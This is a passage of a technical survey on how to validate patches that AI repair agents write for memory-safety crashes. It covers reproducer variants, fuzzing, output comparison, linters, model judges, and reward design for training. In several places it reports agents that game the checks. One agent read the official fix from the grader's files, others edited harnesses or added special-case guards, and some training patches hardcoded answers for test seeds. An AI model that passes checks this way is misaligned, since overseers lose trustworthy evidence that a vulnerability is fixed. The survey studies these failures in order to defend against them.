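| Error | Error | None; probably a different defect |

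A patch passes if neither the original reproducer nor any variant triggers a sanitizer error. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol stopped the original crash in 97.2% of tasks and all the variants in 81.7%, or 33 fewer tasks. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 dropped further, from 97.7% to 75.6%. The average across all 11 agents dropped from 83.1% to about 66%.

Variants mainly expose guards that cover too little, such as Codex's resized vector in RDKit. They miss patches that delete or alter a feature, and patches that fail only on inputs the fuzzers are unlikely to generate, such as the table field with 62 quote marks. Producing the variants takes only 20 minutes of fuzzing per bug, and the resulting files can test every later patch.

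Running the same input more times can also catch unrepaired bugs that crash only on some runs. The AIxCC organisers ran each reproducer 100 times by default, compared with ten times for Le and colleagues. An unrepaired bug that crashes on one run in ten has a 35% chance of passing ten runs, but only about a 1 in 38,000 chance of passing 100. One AIxCC vulnerability in systemd crashed only on the second execution. Zhang, Park and colleagues report that systems which ran each input once discarded valid reproducers for this vulnerability. A patch that changed nothing would also have passed a single run.

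The choice of sanitizer also matters. An AIxCC bug in the video decoder dav1d was a signed integer overflow, which AddressSanitizer does not detect. Only a build with UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer, which reports operations that C leaves undefined, could show whether a patch had fixed it.

### Fuzzing the patched program

AutoPatchBench, Meta's benchmark, fuzzes each patched program, rather than the vulnerable one, for ten minutes with the harness that found the crash. The fuzzer can then reach code that the patch added and code that the original crash had blocked. Opad and Fix2Fit, which predate language-model repair, applied the same idea.

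In a trial on 113 of the simpler bugs, Meta's basic patch generator with Llama 4 Maverick produced 73 patches that stopped the original crash. Security experts examined 44 that had also survived the fuzzing and accepted only five. If those 44 were all the survivors, fuzzing had rejected 29 of the 73 patches, but 89% of the survivors were still wrong. The rate is so high partly because this generator could edit only one function on the crash stack and ran no existing tests. Even with longer fuzzing, about 19% of the Codex and Kumushi patches that survived 12 hours still missed the root cause.

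Post-patch fuzzing can also raise false alarms. *Program Analysis Guided LLM Agent for Proof-of-Concept Generation* (2026), which describes an agent that writes reproducers, gives two explanations for a crash in a patched program. Either the patch is incomplete, or the input triggered a different vulnerability that the patch wasn't meant to fix. The second happens because the agent, like a fuzzer, tries to cover as much code as possible, including unrelated parts of the program.

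Fuzzing a patched program can also trigger crashes from unrelated bugs. Meta avoided most of these false alarms in its benchmark by including only bugs whose official fix survived fuzzing without a new crash. A repair loop can't assume the program is free of other bugs, but it can run the new crashing input on the unpatched program. If the unpatched program runs cleanly, the patch probably introduced the error. If it also crashes, the error type and stack trace may show whether the cause is the bug being repaired, although variants of one bug can crash in different places.

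### What the AIxCC finalists ran

The AIxCC organisers scored patches against every team's reproducers, so most of the systems replayed several reproducers before submitting a patch, and two also fuzzed some of their patched programs. Buttercup could also submit reproducers chosen to break rivals' patches, according to Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals*, a preview of the competition based on interviews with the teams. The table combines figures from Zhang, Park and colleagues.

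| System | Reproducers replayed before submission | Fuzzing after the patch | Correct patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artiphishell | Up to 20 per vulnerability | 5 minutes | 11 of 11 |
| Atlantis | All | None | 31 of 37 |
| Buttercup | Up to 15 per sanitizer | None | 19 of 24 |
| BugBuster | All | None | 3 of 4 |
| Lacrosse | 1 | None | 1 of 3 |
| RoboDuck | All | None | 20 of 63 |
| FuzzingBrain | Up to 5 | 25 seconds, only for patches without a reproducer | 14 of 60 |

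Zhang, Park and colleagues observe that the more accurate systems all used several reproducers, post-patch fuzzing or review by a language model. This is only a correlation, and the less accurate systems also used such checks. RoboDuck replayed every reproducer it had, yet fewer than a third of its patches were correct, probably because it generated patches in parallel without removing duplicates.

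FuzzingBrain's result provides little evidence about its checks. According to *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (2025), a missing parameter in one function call made the validation processes crash silently, and the system submitted many patches without replaying any known reproducer.

The best evidence for post-patch fuzzing is that all 11 of Artiphishell's scored patches were correct, but this is a small sample. A system that gets 76% of its patches right would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 11 right. Artiphishell also waited at least an hour before submitting and favoured patches that stopped more reproducers, and it may have patched easier bugs. Running the seven systems on one platform with individual checks switched off would separate these effects, but nobody has done this yet.

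Building a program can take longer than fuzzing it for a few minutes. One version of Wireshark took 492 seconds to build, longer than Artiphishell's whole fuzzing run. On another Wireshark challenge, the build took most of the 30 minutes that Atlantis allowed for each vulnerability, and the system ran out of time before it found a patch.

### Three checks on benign inputs

PatchBench uses three checks to test whether a patch preserves the program's behaviour. The first runs the patched program on the benign inputs and looks for sanitizer errors, which would mean the patch had introduced a new memory error. The second compares the program's output on those inputs with the reference-patched version's output. The third runs the project's unit tests and requires the patched program to pass every test that the reference version passes.

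The output comparison needs the most preparation. Shen and colleagues modify each harness to record what the library produces, such as decoded values, parsed objects or file contents. They run the reference version three times on each input and discard any input whose output varies. Some harnesses reject nearly all fuzzed data, so every version of the program would return the same failure and any patch would pass. To avoid this for RDKit, a script wraps each input in the minimum structure a molecule file needs.

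| Check | Average pass rate, 11 agents | Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| No sanitizer error | 95.7% | 98.1% |
| Same output as the reference | 75.5% | 80.3% |
| Unit tests | 79.9% | 89.7% |
| All three | 63.4% | 70.9% |

New memory errors are rare, so a loop that checks only for crashes on benign inputs will reject few wrong patches. Output comparison and unit tests reject far more, and the two mostly reject different patches. Codex failed the output comparison on 42 of the 213 tasks and the unit tests on 22. It failed at least one of the three checks on 62 tasks, so the unit tests and the sanitizer caught 20 failures that the output comparison missed.

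These rates cover all tasks, including those where the patch didn't stop the crash. RoboDuck passed all three checks on 51.6% of the tasks but stopped the original crash on only 46.5%, because a patch that has little effect on the program can pass the checks without fixing the crash. The checks are therefore useful only when combined with crashing inputs. Of the 87 tasks that Codex failed, it failed only the benign-input checks and unit tests on 48, only the original reproducer or its variants on 25, and both groups on 14.

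When Shen and colleagues removed only the output comparison, the share of tasks counted as solved rose by an average of 8.1 percentage points, ranging from 4.7 for RoboDuck to 11.3 for OpenHands with GPT-5. For Codex, the rise was 8.5 points, which corresponds to the 18 patches that only this check rejected. The researchers' manual review confirmed that all 18 were wrong and that none was an artefact of the comparison. The check clearly catches real errors, although a sample of 18 is still consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 15% among such rejections.

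The output comparison can miss wrong output on inputs that crashed the original program. PatchBench counts an input as benign only if the vulnerable program also handled it without an error. In the comma-separated-table code, the field `a"b` crashed the original program, so it would count as a variant, which PatchBench checks only for sanitizer errors. The crash-site fix that drops the closing quote mark would pass on `a"b`, and it outputs plain words correctly, so only a unit test with a quoted field would reject it. The PHP call `range(9.9, '0')` is a real example of a valid input that used to crash, and a developer's test was needed to show that the patch mishandled it. Comparing outputs for variants as well, wherever the reference patch accepts them, would catch many of these errors.

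### Comparing state inside the program

AutoPatchBench checks for changed behaviour inside the running program instead of in its final output. A debugger script runs the agent's version and the officially fixed version on inputs from fuzzing. Since the two patches may be in different functions, the script compares the call stacks leading to each and finds the nearest function they share. Just above that function in the call stack, after the patched code has returned, it records and compares the two versions' arguments, return values and local variables.

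In the table code, one repair changes `quoted_size` and the other changes `write_quoted`. `quote_field` calls both functions, so the comparison happens after it returns, when the missing quote mark would be visible in the returned string.

This check caused a steep drop in Meta's measured success. With each of the models tried, the patch generator stopped the crash for around 60% of the 113 bugs, but only 5 to 11% of the bugs had a patch that also passed the fuzzing and the state comparison. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the rate fell from 61.1% to 5.3%. The experts' review of the 44 Llama patches shows how far to trust the comparison itself:

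| | Passed the comparison | Failed the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Experts accepted | 5 | 0 |
| Experts rejected | 7 | 32 |

The comparison caught 32 of the 39 wrong patches that fuzzing had missed. But 7 of the 12 patches it passed were wrong, so even the low final rates probably overstate how many bugs the generator repaired. Some of these errors may have occurred because Meta counts two versions as behaving the same if both time out, or because the reproducer for some bugs never reached the official fix, which left nothing to compare.

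Shen and colleagues object that this method can reject good patches, because two programs that behave identically may have different internal states. In the table code, one correct repair allocates exactly the bytes a field needs and another allocates `2 * strlen(s) + 3`. Both write the same text, but a comparison that included the buffer size would report a difference. Meta's method reduces this risk by comparing state above the patched functions and ignoring fields that vary between runs or have "build" or "time" in their names. It rejected none of the five correct patches, but five is too few to answer the objection. Comparing final output avoids most of the problem but requires writing code for each harness to record that output.

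### Checks without a known good patch

PatchBench and AutoPatchBench both depend on a correct patch, which a loop repairing a new bug does not have. Each check has a weaker form that the loop can use:

| Check | What the known good patch provides | What a repair loop can use |
|---|---|---|
| Variants | A filter for crashes with other causes | Error type and crash stack |
| Sanitizer on benign inputs | Confirmation that the input is harmless | A clean run of the unpatched program |
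| Output or state comparison | The expected result | The unpatched program's result |
| Unit tests | The list of tests that should pass | The tests that passed before the patch |

The largest loss is in the comparison, because the unpatched program contains a bug. Sarker and Lahiri (2026), in *DeepDiff*, study how well it works as a reference anyway. They flag a patch if they can find an input *x* for which

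    the unpatched program runs on x without an error, and
    the patched program behaves differently on x

For example, the smart-card library OpenSC converted a name in a file to a number and used that number as an array index without checking its range. A wrong patch added a range check but also reversed the test for a successful conversion, so the program rejected every valid name. The patch compiled, stopped the crash and passed the developers' tests. Running both versions on one valid name exposes the mistake, because the unpatched program creates a file for that name and the patched one does not.

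Sarker and Lahiri measure behaviour by logging the values that the affected function writes to its variables. They tested the method on 385 patches, all of which stopped the original crash. Of these, 134 were correct. They made the other 251 by introducing small errors into developers' patches, such as a reversed condition or an off-by-one limit.

| Inputs and check | Wrong patches flagged | Correct patches flagged |
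|---|---|---|
| Model-written inputs, crashes and build failures only | 6% | – |
| Mutated reproducers, comparison | 10% | 6% |
| Inputs from a model that saw the bug and the code, comparison | 46% | 16% |
| Inputs from a model that first looked for likely differences, comparison | 64% | 18% |

Both the comparison and the inputs matter. With inputs written by a model (Claude Opus 4.6 in this study), comparing behaviour raised the share of wrong patches caught from 6% to 64%. With mutated reproducers, the comparison caught only 10%. The model can read the patch and write an input that reaches the changed condition, which random changes to a crashing file seldom do.

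Sarker and Lahiri attribute only 29% of the false alarms to limitations of their method, such as a renamed variable that looks like a new value. Correct fixes often change behaviour on inputs that never crashed. In another OpenSC bug, the program released a structure and then used it whenever a function returned 0. The developers fixed the crash by changing the condition from `!rv` to `rv < 0`, which also made the program stop on negative error codes it had previously ignored. The comparison correctly reports this change, and someone has to decide whether it is an improvement.

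Suppose 40 of 100 plausible patches are wrong. At these rates, the check would flag about 26 of them and about 11 of the 60 correct ones. The remaining 63 patches would include 14 wrong ones, so the share of accepted patches that are wrong would fall from 40% to about 22%, but the 37 flagged patches would need review. Real results could be worse, because the wrong patches in this study were artificial and every bug had its fix in the same function as the vulnerability, while agents' mistakes often involve the wrong function.

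The unpatched program also provides no expected result for inputs that crash it. Both repairs of the table code match the original on every plain word, and every field with a quote mark triggers the overflow, so comparing them with the original can't distinguish the two repairs. The original can also be wrong on inputs that don't crash it. In the mruby bug, the compiler silently produced wrong arguments for some of these inputs. A correct patch changes those results and looks like a regression, whereas the agent's type check in the virtual machine preserves them.

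In *Web Application Vulnerability Repair via Context-Aware Fault Localization and Directed Differential Fuzzing*, Wang and Meng send the same altered requests to the original and patched versions of a PHP web application. They reject a patch if any variant of the attack still works, if the patch causes new PHP errors, or if the two versions respond differently to a harmless request. To limit false alarms, they strip timestamps and random tokens from the responses and repeat any request that gives a mismatch. The model then receives the details of each failure and tries again. Without these checks, 35.7% of the defective patches would have gone unnoticed.

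A final test on variants and benign inputs kept out of the loop would catch patches that work only on the inputs already reported to the model.

### Patches that pass every check

Some wrong patches pass even PatchBench's full set of checks. Shen and colleagues report that manual review found 7.1% of passing Codex patches (about 9 of 126) and 6.8% of passing Atlantis patches (about 7 of 103) to be incomplete. With samples this small, the true rate for either system could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 13%.

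Shen and colleagues call these patches too invasive. They change the program's state around the defect in ways that none of the test inputs exercise. More fuzzing might expose some of them, but it cannot guarantee that every relevant path runs. Shen and colleagues suggest using symbolic execution to construct inputs that run both the code the agent edited and the code the developers fixed.

That remedy also requires a known fix, as does the output comparison. Without the comparison, 144 Codex patches would have passed, and at least 27 of them (19%) would have been wrong.

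## Limits on edits, checks on the diff and review by a second model

A repair system can also restrict which edits it accepts, or examine the diff (the lines a patch adds and removes). These defences need no new inputs, and many need no known good patch. They range from prompt instructions, which a model may not follow, to file permissions, which it normally cannot bypass.

### Instructions in the prompt

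The AIxCC rules barred patches from changing the harnesses or the functional tests. Team Atlanta wrote this rule and several of its own into the prompts of its agents. Team Atlanta's *Ensembles of Agents for Robust and Effective Automated Patching* reproduces the instructions for MultiRetrieval, one of the agents in Atlantis. In paraphrase:

- Leave the harness and all other fuzzing code alone, including macros and flags. This code triggers the bug but does not cause it.
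- If a new error appears only in the harness, treat the last patch as a failure.
- Do not change tests or break existing features.
- Do not remove a feature to avoid the crash. A patch may consist only of deletions if the deleted code is malicious.
- Do not widen error handling so that it catches too many kinds of exception.

Stating these rules in a prompt doesn't enforce them. Kim, Han and colleagues acknowledge in their technical report, *ATLANTIS* (2025), that such instructions can fail because developers make mistakes and model output is unpredictable. Atlantis still produced the patch that caught a JSON parser's exception and returned null. *CodeMechanic* describes a similar failure, in which the model wrote the guard with a literal memory address even though the prompt prohibited it.

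An instruction can also forbid a correct patch. The official fix for a double free planted in libxml2 deletes a single line, which the rule on deletions would forbid if taken literally.

Vincent, another agent in Atlantis, works from requirements as well as prohibitions. Kim, Han and colleagues developed it after their other agents kept failing on a bug in nginx. When a request repeats the `Prefer` header, the server frees the stored header but keeps the pointer to it, so a third copy frees the same memory again. Those agents typically just set the pointer to null. The intended patch also ends the request as invalid and returns an error. Vincent first prompts the model to list properties that the project's code must satisfy. For this bug, the list included a consistent response to invalid headers, which the simpler patches lacked.

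In the AIxCC final, Vincent submitted patches for 27 of the 37 crashes it attempted, compared with 29 of 36 for MultiRetrieval. Vincent's additional step therefore did not produce plausible patches for more crashes. It may have produced better patches, but the organisers did not disclose which ones they had accepted.

### Separating the agent from the checks

An agent needs the source code and usually the reproducer and build scripts, but it does not need permission to change the harness or tests, or access to the official fix. In Le and colleagues' PHP case, a convenient setup had given the agent both, and it reproduced the developers' patch from the grader's files. An early version of their framework ran the agent as root, with unrestricted permissions, to avoid build errors. The prompt directed the agent to a metadata directory for build and test instructions, and that directory also held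 the developers' patch and test.

The task was to fix a null-pointer bug in PHP's debugger. The agent's first six actions all involved the metadata directory, where a configuration file gave the location of the official patch. The agent needed only permission to read the directory, not root access. Since it could also write there, it could have changed the tests that would grade its work.

Le and colleagues now copy the permitted files to a separate location before the agent starts, and they recommend running the agent as an ordinary user. Only the grader's container has the full directory. Permissions can also be too strict, and an agent that cannot install the packages a build requires may fail for reasons unrelated to its ability to repair code.

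The final check should then start from files that the agent has never touched. One way to arrange this is:

```
check(diff):
    remove from diff any edits to harnesses, tests or build files
    tree = clean copy of the vulnerable source + remaining diff
    build tree with the grader's own scripts and compiler flags
    replay the reproducers and run the tests
```

Removing forbidden edits from a patch, instead of rejecting the whole patch, avoids penalising an agent for adding a regression test. A patch that works only because of a forbidden edit, such as PatchAgent's change to the libavc harness, will still fail the replay. Making the harness and tests read-only in the agent's workspace also helps, because the agent finds out at once that it cannot edit them.

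Atlantis used a stricter version of this check. Its agents tested their patches on builds that reused earlier results to save time. The central coordinator then rebuilt each patch and replayed the crash with the organisers' unmodified scripts. Team Atlanta considers this recheck more reliable than prompting. The coordinator used simple rules to spot harness edits and accepted changes only to source files, which it identified with the organisers' file-type detector. This restriction also excludes any repair that needs a different build option or configuration file.

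*MJOLNIR* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) describes the same kind of check in reverse. Its system looks for bugs in security firmware and writes tests to demonstrate them, and an automatic check of the diff confirms that the agent changed only test files. A model also reviews each test, because a test can replace the code it is supposed to exercise with a fake version, and a list of changed files doesn't show that. Repair has the same gap, because an edit to a permitted source file can still delete an assertion or turn off the sanitizer for one function, and finding such an edit requires reading the changed lines.

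### Anti-patterns

A linter is a program that checks code against fixed rules without running it. Tan, Yoshida and colleagues, in *Anti-patterns in Search-Based Program Repair* (2016), developed such rules for patches. They read the patches that GenProg and SPR had produced for the GenProg benchmark and looked for features that were common in the wrong ones and almost absent from correct ones. From these they derived seven forbidden edits, or anti-patterns:

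1. Deleting a `return`, an exit, an assertion or a call to an error function
2. Deleting an `if`, a `switch` or a loop
3. Deleting the only statement in a block
4. Deleting an assignment to a variable that a later `if` tests
5. Deleting the update of a loop counter
6. Inserting a `return` or `goto` anywhere except at the end of a block
7. Inserting a condition that is always true or always false

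With the rules built in, both tools skipped forbidden edits before running any tests. The table counts one patch per bug, for bugs from the GenProg benchmark and CoREBench.

| Tool | Correct patches | Correct, with the rules | Wrong patches | Wrong, with the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 3 | 2 | 73 | 70 |
| SPR | 12 | 13 | 59 | 57 |

The share of wrong patches barely changed, because when the rules blocked one wrong patch, the search usually continued until it found another. But the new patches were often less harmful, and GenProg removed less functionality for 19 of the bugs. Some patches in the "wrong" columns may be correct, because Tan and colleagues counted a patch as correct only if it was nearly identical to the developers' version.

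SPR can produce several patches for one bug. On CoREBench, it produced 87 patches, all of them wrong, and the rules removed 33, leaving 54. Because there were no correct patches to discard, this result doesn't show whether the rules would keep correct ones.

The GenProg benchmark is a better test of false alarms, though with very few correct patches. There the rules blocked a correct GenProg repair that deleted an `if` statement. They also led SPR to a correct patch for a PHP bug, where it had previously inserted an early `return`. Simply banning deletions worked less well than the seven rules. A version of GenProg that could not delete code sometimes inserted an early `return` that skipped many lines.

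Later results are also mixed. *Anti patterns for Java Automated Program Repair Tools* reports that similar rules cut the number of plausible patches for 14 Java bugs from 67 to 29, but this drop doesn't show that the discarded patches were wrong. *Validation of Automatically Generated Patches* (2019) applied the seven rules to the output of three newer tools. The filter needed little more computation than a text search, but it had "some destructive effects".

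The ban on inserted returns is particularly unsuitable for memory errors. It would reject this ordinary bounds check:

```c
if (length > capacity) return -1;
```

Wang and colleagues reviewed patches by Codex and Kumushi and found that bounds checks were the most common kind of root-cause fix, so a linter for crash repairs needs different rules.

### Possible rules for crash repairs

The rules below are proposals based on the kinds of wrong patch described earlier. Their hit rates and false-alarm rates are unknown.

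| Flag a patch if it | Wrong patch it might catch | Correct patch it might flag |
|---|---|---|
| removes an assertion | The program continues with bad data | The assertion itself was wrong |
| only deletes lines | A feature has gone | A second `free` or a backdoor has gone |
| adds a constant found in the reproducer or the sanitizer report | A special case for one input, or a fixed memory address | A check for a file format's signature |
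| turns off a sanitizer for a function | The error is still there but goes unreported | Code that scans memory on purpose |

Two invented patches show how the rules work. The first is for the comma-separated-table code, whose reproducer is `a"b`:

```diff
 char *quote_field(const char *s) {
+    if (strcmp(s, "a\"b") == 0) return NULL;
     char *buf = malloc(quoted_size(s));
```

The linter decodes the new string into bytes and finds those bytes in the reproducer, so it flags the patch. The flag is correct because every other field with a quote mark still overflows the buffer.

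The other patch repairs a double free:

```diff
 void free_table(struct table *t) {
     free(t->header);
     free(t->rows);
-    free(t->header);
     free(t);
 }
```

This patch correctly deletes the second call for the same block, but the linter flags it because it only deletes a line.

False alarms of this kind could be fairly common. Kim, Han and colleagues list the official fixes for 34 planted bugs from an AIxCC practice round, and four of them (12%) only delete lines. The proportion is probably lower for ordinary bugs, because the planted ones include backdoors.

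A flagged patch should therefore get another check instead of being rejected automatically. If the patch deletes a `free`, the system could test for memory leaks, which would pass the patch above but catch one that deleted the only `free`. If a patch turns off a sanitizer for a function, the system can turn it back on and replay the crash. A removed assertion needs human review.

The rule on constants needs a minimum length. In a reproducer of 1,000 random bytes, the chance that a particular one-byte value appears somewhere is

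    1 − (255/256)^1000 ≈ 98%

so nearly every small number in a patch would trigger the rule. A particular four-byte value would appear with a chance of only about 1 in 4 million. But a minimum length also makes the rule easy to avoid, even by accident. If the first patch tested for `strlen(s) == 3` instead, it would still stop the crash on `a"b` without containing any of the reproducer's text.

These rules would also miss most of the wrong patches that researchers have found. Just over half of the failures that Shen and colleagues reviewed were incomplete local guards, which look like ordinary defensive code. The type check in mruby and the resized vector in RDKit break none of the four rules.

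### Limits on the size of a patch

Some systems limit how much code a patch can change. Martian, one of Atlantis's agents, identifies a faulty function and then edits only that function. Kim, Han and colleagues chose this design to keep the model's context short and to make Martian different from agents that edit whole files.

The limit helps only if the agent chooses the right function. In the table code, the correct repair fits inside `quoted_size`. If the agent picks `write_quoted`, where the crash occurs, it cannot add a proper bounds check, because that function does not receive the buffer's size. Passing the size in would require changing `quote_field` as well.

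Of the 34 official fixes from the practice round, two change two files each, and 13 change more than one place in the code, sometimes within a single function. Martian produced plausible patches for both two-file bugs. A narrow patch can therefore pass a replay and the project's tests even when the official fix was wider, but passing doesn't show that either patch was correct.

In the final, Martian submitted patches for 20 of 43 crashes (47%) and MultiRetrieval for 29 of 36 (81%). Martian's one-function limit may explain part of the difference, as Shen and colleagues argue, but the agents also used different models and workflows, and a server that Martian depended on failed to start. Martian was the only agent to fix one of the bugs in shadowsocks, a network proxy. Running an agent with a strict limit alongside agents without one is safer than applying the limit to every patch.

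### Choosing among accepted patches

A second model can compare several patches that have passed the automatic checks and choose one. Atlantis did not do this in the competition, because later submissions earned fewer points and waiting for several agents could have stalled the system.

Team Atlanta later tested selection on the patches from its 2026 experiment with ten combinations of agent and model. The selector was GitHub's Copilot with GPT-5.3 Codex. The team told it only that the candidates had passed the tests and might still be wrong. The team had already reviewed every patch by hand, so it could score each choice.

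The team varied the number of candidates from three to ten. On vulnerabilities with at least one wrong candidate, the selector beat the best single agent at every number except seven and eight, where they tied. Across all vulnerabilities, it matched or beat the best agent. Three candidates gave the best average result. One trial with eight did better by a single patch, but cost grows in proportion to the number of candidates, so the team considers three the practical choice.

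Team Atlanta suggests that selection works because a patch with redundant checks or unrelated changes looks worse beside one that repairs the cause directly. Counting votes would not work as well, because two correct patches can be written quite differently.

The selector always has to choose a patch, even if all of them are wrong. Yu, Shi and colleagues' results for PVBench suggest how often this could happen. Every accepted patch failed the developer's test for 28.2% of the bugs, and 6.7% had no accepted patch at all. Among bugs with at least one accepted patch, the share with no good candidate was

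    28.2 / (100 − 6.7) ≈ 30%

Even a perfect selector choosing from all of those patches, up to 30 per bug, would have picked a wrong one for about 30% of bugs. Of all accepted PVBench patches, 42.3% were wrong, so perfect selection would have reduced the error rate by less than a third.

A system can avoid this ceiling by letting the second model write a new patch. In *ExploreRepair* (Tran, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026), three agents investigate a vulnerability separately. One examines the code's structure, one examines its intended behaviour, and one writes its own reproducer. Other models then combine their findings and patches, and the last of these models may reject an assumption that all the earlier proposals share. On 169 vulnerabilities from PatchEval, the system repaired 71.6% with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 14.2 percentage points more than a single agent with the same model. With GPT-5.6-Luna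 it repaired 39.6%, a gain of 7.1 points. Both the separate investigations and the final combination contribute to the gain.

### Models as judges

A judge evaluates each patch separately, so it can reject every candidate. Three of the AIxCC finalists used one, according to Zhang, Park and colleagues. In Atlantis, a model reviewed some of the patches to check that they addressed the root cause and followed the planned strategy. Artiphishell's judge checked every patch for superficial fixes and side effects, while FuzzingBrain's reviewed only patches without a reproducer. The competition results do not isolate the effect of these judges.

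*Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) measured how accurately Gemini 2.5 Pro judged patches for sanitizer bugs at Google. The 115 patches covered 48 bugs, mostly data races and reads of uninitialised memory, and all had made the failing test pass. For each bug, Gemini used the bug report and the official fix to draft a rubric listing the requirements for a valid repair. Developers corrected the rubric, and Gemini then judged the patches against it. Three people judged the same patches and discussed any disagreements.

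| Patches | Valid patches that the judge approved | Approved patches that were valid |
|---|---|---|
| The 70% on which all three people agreed at first | 94% | 80% |
| All 115 | 93% | 65% |

Even with a corrected rubric, about a third of the patches the judge approved were invalid. The developers also had to revise 44 of the 50 draft rubrics. A rubric can also be too strict. One illustrative example requires a particular C++ syntax for initializing a variable, so it would reject a patch that correctly set the same value another way.

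Some of the judge's errors reflect uncertainty about what counts as a valid patch. In a preliminary study, three of the researchers wrote their own rubrics for five bugs and judged 52 patches. Their agreement was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. When three new people used shared rubrics, agreement rose to 0.66.

Other studies report similar accuracy. In *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026), a benchmark of Linux kernel crashes, a judge agreed with about 90% of earlier manual comparisons on 79 bugs. *PATCHEVAL* (2025) found about 80% agreement between model judges and a combination of replay and unit tests. The judges sometimes rejected a valid patch because it was written differently from the official one. These comparisons depend on an official fix, so they are better evidence about grading a benchmark than about repairing a new bug.

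### Shared mistakes and false alarms

A judge is useful only if it catches mistakes that the patch's author missed. Suppose 40 of 100 plausible patches are wrong, and a judge approves 90% of the correct ones:

| Wrong patches that the judge rejects | Approved patches | Share of approved patches that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 54 correct, 8 wrong | 13% |
| 30% | 54 correct, 28 wrong | 34% |

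The lower row could describe a judge that misunderstands the same code the author misunderstood. Researchers who had tested this judge on simple artificial errors might have expected the result in the upper row. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), a study of models that review hardware designs, found that tests with artificial bugs hid cases in which the models missed real bugs.

Adding more reviewers doesn't help if they all make the same mistake. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) reports an extreme case from bug finding. More than 80 agents agreed that OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had a flaw that would help attackers decrypt messages, even though some had been instructed to argue against the claim. A single practical test showed that the flaw did not exist. If each agent had independently had even a 90% chance of making this mistake, all 80 would have made it only about once in 4,600 cases.

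Reviewers also reject correct code. *RTLReviewBench* found that models reviewing hardware code did this more often than they missed bugs, which was rare. In MacDonald and colleagues' firmware study, review stages that used Gemini 3.8 Flash wrongly dismissed 8 of the 18 known bugs the system had found. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) classifies the reasons models give for rejecting correct programs. The models invent requirements, assume stricter input types, object to speed or style, or call a correct boundary condition wrong. This last mistake would be especially troublesome for memory bugs, where many repairs depend on the choice between `<` and `<=`.

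A false alarm in a repair loop discards a correct patch. The loop then needs another attempt, and the next patch to pass may be wrong. False alarms reduce *c* in the earlier notation, so a judge lowers the share of accepted patches that are wrong only if it rejects wrong patches at a higher rate than correct ones.

*RTLReviewBench* recommends asking a reviewer for its reasoning before its verdict, which was the most effective change in the study. It also recommends combining different models or settling disagreements by simulation, rather than asking one model repeatedly. A crash-repair loop can do the equivalent of simulation by asking the reviewer for an input on which the patch misbehaves and then running it. Sarker and Lahiri found that models can often write such inputs. If the run confirms the objection, the loop can reject the patch and return the input to the agent. If the reviewer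 cannot produce a working example, the objection may still be right, but a person should examine the patch before the loop discards it.

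## Using reproducer and sanitizer results as a training reward

Developers can also use the results of a repair loop's checks to train the model. Reinforcement learning converts these results into a number, called the reward, and adjusts the model to make high-reward attempts more likely. If the checks accept a wrong patch, that one program stays vulnerable, but rewarding the patch in training also makes the model more likely to write similar patches for later bugs. Le and colleagues make this argument about benchmarks, whose passing attempts often become training data, but they did not train a model to test it.

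A simple reward for crash repair is 1 if a patch passes all of the loop's checks (the build, the replay and the existing tests) and 0 otherwise.

### One group of eight patches

A common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model write several patches for the same bug and compares their rewards:

    advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes the text of an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if its advantage is negative, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Suppose that three of eight patches are correct, three are wrong but pass the checks, and two fail the checks. The pass/fail reward gives six patches a 1, so the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433. A perfect oracle would reward only the three correct patches.

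| Reward | Correct (3) | Plausible but wrong (3) | Failed (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| Perfect oracle | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |

The pass/fail reward reinforces wrong patches that pass exactly as much as correct ones. Within a group, the share of reinforcement that goes to wrong patches equals the false discovery rate, the fraction of passing patches that are wrong, which is half in this case. If a harder bug produced one correct patch, four wrong patches that pass and three that fail, four fifths of the reinforcement would go to wrong patches.

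An oracle that is too strict causes the opposite problem. If it rejected one of the three correct patches along with all the wrong ones, that patch would get −0.58 and the other two correct patches would each get +1.73.

The model learns nothing from a group in which every patch gets the same reward, because no reward differs from the mean. This limits what a strong model can learn from replay. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol stopped the original crash in 97.2% of PatchBench tasks. If every patch had that chance of passing, all eight patches would pass in about 80% of groups. Codex passed PatchBench's full set of checks in 59.2% of tasks, and at that rate fewer than 2% of groups would have identical rewards. Real bugs differ in difficulty, so both estimates of the share of groups with identical rewards are probably too low.

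### Filtering attempts for supervised training

Supervised training can use the same checks to filter its data. Developers collect attempts, often from a stronger model, keep those that pass, and train a model to imitate them. In the example, the filter would keep six patches, half of them wrong. The model would learn nothing from the two failures, because imitation training discards them instead of giving them a negative advantage.

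Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, measured how many wrong patches get through such a filter in general coding. The main dataset in this part of the audit contains 5,016 attempts that trained a coding model called SWE-agent-LM-32B, all kept because their patches passed the tests. Rajan ran 873 patches that differed from the reference fix and compared their behaviour with it:

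- 530 (60.7%) behaved differently on at least one input.
- 169 (19.4%) behaved differently on an input that the bug report described.
- 60 (6.9%) were wrong fixes, according to a model that reviewed those 169. It judged most of the others harmless, for instance because only the order of the output had changed.

Other reviews by models estimated the share of wrong fixes at between 6.4% and 10.5%, but no person checked the labels. The share was lower in two other datasets, at 5.4% in R2E-Gym and 2.3% in a sample from NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces.

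Some of the wrong fixes would matter for security. One stopped a login service from requiring an encrypted connection. Another checked for the tests' random seeds and returned answers from a stored table.

These rates are far below the roughly two in five found among crash-stopping patches on hard bugs. The tests in these datasets check a program's results, whereas a replay checks only for an error, and many of the bugs were small faults inserted on purpose. A filter that used only replay would probably keep a larger share of wrong patches.

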